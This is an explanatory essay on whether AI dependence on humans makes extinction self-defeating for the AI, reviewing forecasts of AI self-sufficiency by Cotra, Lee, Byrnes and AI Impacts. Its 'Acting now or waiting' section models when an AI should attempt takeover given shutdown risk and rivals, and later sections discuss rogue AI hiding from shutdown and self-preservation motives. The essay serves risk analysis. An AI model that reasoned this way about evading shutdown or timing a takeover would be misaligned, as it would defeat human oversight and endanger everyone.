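Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that competition favours cooperative AI only under certain conditions. Users can abandon a system that treats them badly, but this encourages cooperation only if the same parties meet repeatedly and recognize each other, and if cheats lose their reputation or suffer some other penalty before the damage builds up. They argue that AI often fails to meet these conditions because its dealings may be anonymous and its owners can retrain it or hide behind other companies. They cite experiments in which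 AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### Policies that undermine themselves

Trivedi and colleagues also describe how a system can damage what it relies on by being good at its task. Developers usually train AI on a world that doesn't respond to it. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems notice what it does and change their behaviour, so the patterns it learned to exploit may disappear.

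A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. Let J_train be its score against past behaviour and J_deploy its score once others have adapted. Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining if

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

Each ∇ is the direction of policy change that would raise that score fastest. When the product is negative, the change that looks best in training makes the released system perform worse.

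In one of their scenarios, AI agents make false restaurant bookings to keep tables available for users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, prices rise in response to demand that doesn't exist, and people can't get a table even though some are empty. Suppose each extra false booking is worth £10 to the agent's users if restaurants do nothing, but the restaurants' response costs those users £12. The training score rises by 10 and the real score falls by 2, so the product of the two changes is −20 and the policy is self-undermining. If the response cost only £6, the real score would rise by 4 and users would still gain from the policy.

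The result therefore depends on others reacting strongly enough, and in ways that hurt the system. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that more capable systems may provoke stronger reactions because they exploit patterns more thoroughly. They doubt that better prediction would solve the problem. A widely used AI creates unprecedented situations, and people who know it is predicting them may change their behaviour as a result.

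The restaurants are still there afterwards, unlike the lichen or whales. Another of their scenarios is closer to the loss of a support. Radiologists who use an AI to read scans get less practice reading them without it, so they catch fewer of its errors. The AI then learns from their confirmations, and its mistakes become harder to correct. The hospital has as many radiologists as before, but the AI has lost much of the independent judgement it relied on, in a similar way to the data centre without a training school.

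A system that kept learning after its release could detect a falling score and stop the behaviour causing it. This would work for a single booking agent that lost £2 on every false booking because it gained £10 but bore the full £12 cost. If three competing agents share that cost equally, each gains £10 from its own false booking and loses only £4, so there is no falling score to make it stop. None of the three policies is self-undermining by the formal definition, because each agent's own score rises with every false booking it makes. But when all three agents make one, each group of users ends up £2 worse off.

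## What dependence on humans means for extinction arguments

In some arguments that AI could cause human extinction, everyone dies suddenly. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied in an essay that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too.

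An AI depends on people to run the power stations that supply its data centres and to replace the parts that break. The graphics processors (GPUs) in those data centres last about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can carry out each step, and much of what they know is in their engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone before it could do without them would therefore lose the power and parts it needs to keep running. This claim is narrower than Neyer's case for a gentle AI, because it concerns only an AI that kills everyone that early.

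A clever enough AI might be able to run the whole supply chain itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that the AI could not be sure without trying. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and can't make a computer chip. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live all over the world.

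An AI that depended on humans might still kill them if it did not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, which is the usual explanation of why an AI would kill everyone. AI Impacts grants that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

One reader complained that the essay never considers these problems from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce them. The answer about practice is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because an AI may not have to practise in secret. A chip company that bought robots to repair its machines would want them to improve.

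*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that people will hand over control in this way because doing so is profitable. It gives the hypothetical example of two investment firms with equally good AI. One firm checks every recommendation before trading, while the other trades at once and makes far more money. If people hand over chip factories and power stations for the same reason, AI will still depend on them until the automation is complete, but people will end that dependence themselves.

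### How long AI will need people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed defining a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her definition appeared in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Such a population would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. An AI that could run a power station would not meet the definition if people still ran all the power stations.

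Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. (An older estimate of more than a century, in Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), adds little, because it comes from chatbots' ratings of how hard 21 technologies would be to develop.)

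Lee would not be surprised if AI became intelligent enough within ten years. Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robot bodies. Lee doubts that the hands of today's humanoid robots come close to human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick up fragile objects without crushing them. Cotra suspects that poor control software limits the robots more than poor hands do, just as software was the main limit on self-driving cars.

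Repair may matter even more than dexterity. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is hardly worth buying. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million in ten years. Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so that could be enough if the robots last. If each robot wore out after a week and nobody could repair it, only about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year.

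Robots would also need knowledge that some workers have but nobody has written down, such as the settings one particular machine needs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on semiconductor jobs because chip production can't keep up with demand. By then, AI may also be good enough at learning from its mistakes to work out the rest. Lee wonders whether further automation would speed up the factories much, since they have probably automated most of their routine work already.

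Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need for the jobs that robots can't do. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might eventually be enough, wearing head cameras and taking the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are so spread out. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce enough workers or find enough willing ones.

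Lee's evidence is the slow growth of robot businesses. Six years before the debate, a company called Starship had delivery robots that worked well on pavements, and they still aren't everywhere. This is a good guide to how long such things take when people do the engineering, but a poorer one if AI does much of it, as Cotra expects. On the other hand, Cotra's forecast requires AI to take over every essential job, including those in places where automation brings little profit. Ten years seems short for the last few of those jobs. (Cotra also thinks that a very intelligent AI might skip robots altogether and develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee thinks this could take decades too.)

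On either forecast, AI may be able to plan as well as people for some years before it can operate without them. A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes how this dependence might fade in any one industry. The table illustrates the stages with invented figures for an industry in which people and AI together produce 100 units.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
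| Before adequacy | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy: AI can just keep going alone | 5 | 60 |
| Parity: losing AI would hurt more than losing people | 31 | 30 |
| Supremacy: output would rise without people | 105 | 2 |

Once AI reaches adequacy in all the industries that sustain it, killing everyone is no longer suicidal. But in the table, AI would still lose 95% of its output by doing so, so an AI that wanted to grow would have a strong economic reason to keep people alive for much longer, until it reached supremacy. Cotra thinks AI is already close to adequacy in AI research, but expects the production of chips, power and machines to take longer.

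### A chip, a solar panel and two robots

These forecasts mostly assume that AI will need something like today's industry. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this with a reader in the comments on his essay "Foom & Doom". He imagined that everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from spare parts.

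The reader had argued that such equipment would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, mainly because the power grid would fail. Byrnes answered that solar panels don't need the grid. Many home solar systems shut down in a power cut, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wire. The reader then agreed that an AI of this kind could rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

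Their estimates, along with the one from AI Impacts, differ partly because they describe different equipment.

| What the AI needs | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Days to two weeks (power grid) | 30 years (solar panels) |
| Chips | 5–7 years (AI Impacts) | Decades (Byrnes) |

Byrnes thought that an AI with no way to replace its chips would look after them very carefully, keeping them cool and free of dust. How long the chips last determines how long the AI has to learn to make new ones. Suppose it can salvage 10 million chips. If half of the remaining chips fail every 20 years, it will still have about 300,000 after a century. If half fail every six years, it will have about 100.

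An AI might also get by with a much simpler chip industry than ours. Today's most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. Byrnes pointed out that electron beams can draw finer circuits with much simpler equipment. They are so slow that making chips in quantity would take warehouses full of machines, which people would never pay for, but an AI with no competitors could accept the inefficiency. It would still have to build and power all those machines, and Byrnes agreed that it would be a long while before an AI could run a chip industry alone. The reader had earlier guessed that AIs without modern industry would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

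Byrnes and the reader still disagree about how much computing power such an AI needs. Byrnes expects a future design to match a person with about one chip, while the reader expected the first powerful systems to need far more. If each copy requires thousands of linked chips in a cooled building, a solar panel and two robots will not keep it running. The exchange shows that an AI could in principle survive us with very little equipment, but it doesn't show that the first AI able to kill everyone could run on so little.

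### Acting now or waiting

An AI that expects to become self-sufficient has a reason to wait, but waiting is also risky. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that more training might change the AI's goals, or its developers might replace it with a better model. People might also build a rival, which *But why would the AI kill us?* gives as a reason for an AI not to leave them alone.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI is able to kill everyone and cares only about surviving without people. If it acts now, it has a 20% chance of surviving alone. If it waits ten years, it has a 90% chance, but in each of those years there is a chance q that people will shut it down for good. Waiting ten years is better if

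0.9 × (1 − q)¹⁰ > 0.2

which is true when q is below about 14%. The AI could also wait for less than ten years. The last column shows its best plan if its chance of surviving alone rises by 7 percentage points a year.

| Yearly chance of shutdown | Success if it acts now | Success if it waits ten years | Best wait, with chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 54% | 10 years (54%) |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 7 years (33%) |
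| 14% | 20% | 20% | 4 years (26%) |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 2 years (22%) |
| 30% | 20% | 3% | None (20%) |

If the AI in this example acts too early, everyone else dies and it probably does too. If it waits ten years at a 5% yearly risk of shutdown, people have a 40% chance of shutting it down before it acts. At a 30% yearly risk, they would almost certainly shut it down if it waited, but a risk that high makes the AI act now. A threat of shutdown therefore protects people best when the AI cannot kill them in the meantime.

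Real models may face a yearly risk well above 14%, since companies replace them every few months. But an AI might not count replacement as a loss if it expected the next model to share most of its goals. An AI that expected a successor with very different goals would have more reason to hurry.

The risk of shutdown may also fall as people come to rely on AI, because switching it off will do more damage. *Takeover Not Required* compares this with electricity. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the government ended up asking people only to dim their lights for a minute. A hospital that used AI to save twice as many patients would find it just as hard to give up. In the example, a lower risk of shutdown makes the AI more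 patient but also makes its eventual attempt more likely to succeed.

All this assumes that the AI chooses rationally, and readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about whether it would. One expected some early systems to act too soon and others to wait too long, because nothing in their development would have made them good at this decision. Another thought that any system with a real chance of taking over would reason fairly well. A third pointed out that an AI has other options, such as trading with people, seeking legal rights or arguing publicly for its values. These would be especially attractive to an AI with a poor chance of winning a fight.

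### What dependence does and does not rule out

Dependence makes early extinction unlikely if the AI knows what it needs and cares enough about its future. Such an AI would wait, bargain or try to keep enough people working. Killing everyone would also be hard for an AI that was not yet self-sufficient. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, and two colleagues studied how an AI might try to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Vermeer reports their conclusion that the AI would have to operate without human support, because it would need to continue its efforts after society began to collapse.

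A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild the population eventually. An AI that relied on the power grid would probably stop running before it could find all the survivors. The AI's dependence on people therefore protects the species much better than it protects any individual, since almost everyone would already be dead.

Nor does dependence rule out a takeover that keeps people working. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take firm control of the world while still relying on people for physical jobs. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the AI Impacts essay as it appeared on the forum LessWrong, expected the cheapest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.)

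If AI needs 50 million workers, its self-interest directly protects only about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers, but even if each worker needed nine other people, the total would be only 500 million, or about 6%. Killing everyone else could still easily cause chaos that stopped those 500 million from working.

Yamakawa suggests that people could use AI's dependence as bargaining power, and might delay its self-sufficiency to keep that power. This could work as long as people can withdraw their labour together. It would be much harder if the AI needed only a few thousand people and could replace anyone who refused. Yamakawa also warns that holding back an AI built to preserve itself could turn a disagreement into a lasting conflict.

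An AI may also be strong enough to do enormous harm but too foolish to avoid a mistake that is fatal to itself. Another LessWrong reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose user had told it to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI and gains control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking about what will follow. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work.

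That combination is plausible. The language models that drained a shared energy reserve also did poorly at protecting something they needed. AI Impacts is right that a system without long-term goals has less reason to seek control of the world. But such a system might still do great damage to complete a short task, and the prospect of breaking down next month would not deter it.

Competition can lead even a patient AI to act early. Suppose the AI in the example faces no risk of shutdown but has four rivals, each with a 5% chance per year of seizing control first. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18.5%. That is above the 14% limit, so acting now is better than waiting ten years. The rivals may reason the same way, so each may act before it can survive without humans, even though all would do better if everyone waited.

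Fishing crews under open access face much the same problem. The AIs could avoid it with an agreement that each trusted the others to keep. An AI would also have less reason to rush if its company were so far ahead that the AI had no serious rivals.

### Would a self-defeating AI give warning?

If an AI can attempt a takeover before it can survive one, people may see an early attempt fail. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that the first attempt may come from a weaker system than people expect, and that people may be able to defeat it. The systems that act first will also tend to be overconfident. Suppose ten AIs each have a 20% chance of success, but their estimates range from 5% to 60%. The one that estimates 60% will probably act first, and it has an 80% chance of failing.

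People would then have to understand the failure and respond to it. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people would. They expect a clear disaster to come from a fairly stupid AI, because a superintelligent one would not make such a mistake. Companies could then argue that the solution is smarter AI. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the real danger was the terrorist, and that the world needed better AI to defend against the next pandemic.

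They also argue that people get used to warnings. Each AI escape attempt in a laboratory is only slightly more competent than the last, so none seems like news. Even a great shock may not lead to sensible rules. Before COVID, biosecurity experts were already worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic drew the world's attention to this research, and scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but the research largely continued.

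Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of a useful warning is the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers can't do the same, because nobody understands in enough detail why a model behaves as it does.

The prediction that companies won't react dates from August 2025, and OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 count against it. But those pauses lasted only weeks, and only one company chose to make them. After a failed takeover, many companies and governments would probably have to act at once.

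A warning can also come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which AI experts and current and former officials played out a scenario where an AI openly went rogue. The players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally, but they still lost because locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few ordinary computers. This result depends on the exercise's assumption that such an AI can run on very little hardware. If it needed a data centre, as Byrnes's reader expected, unplugging the servers would have worked much better.

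Some kinds of self-defeat give little warning. Like the fleet that took 130 tonnes of fish a year, an AI that slowly wore out the industry it relied on might keep producing good results until near the end, and people would come to depend on it more in the meantime.

The main weakness of relying on such failures as warnings is that they may harm people as well as the AI. Researchers can wash out a test tube that bacteria have poisoned and start again, but an AI that ruined its own power supply could ruin a country's too. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe for people and otherwise serves as a warning. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is then about 14% if people need three failed attempts before they act, and about 40% if they need ten.
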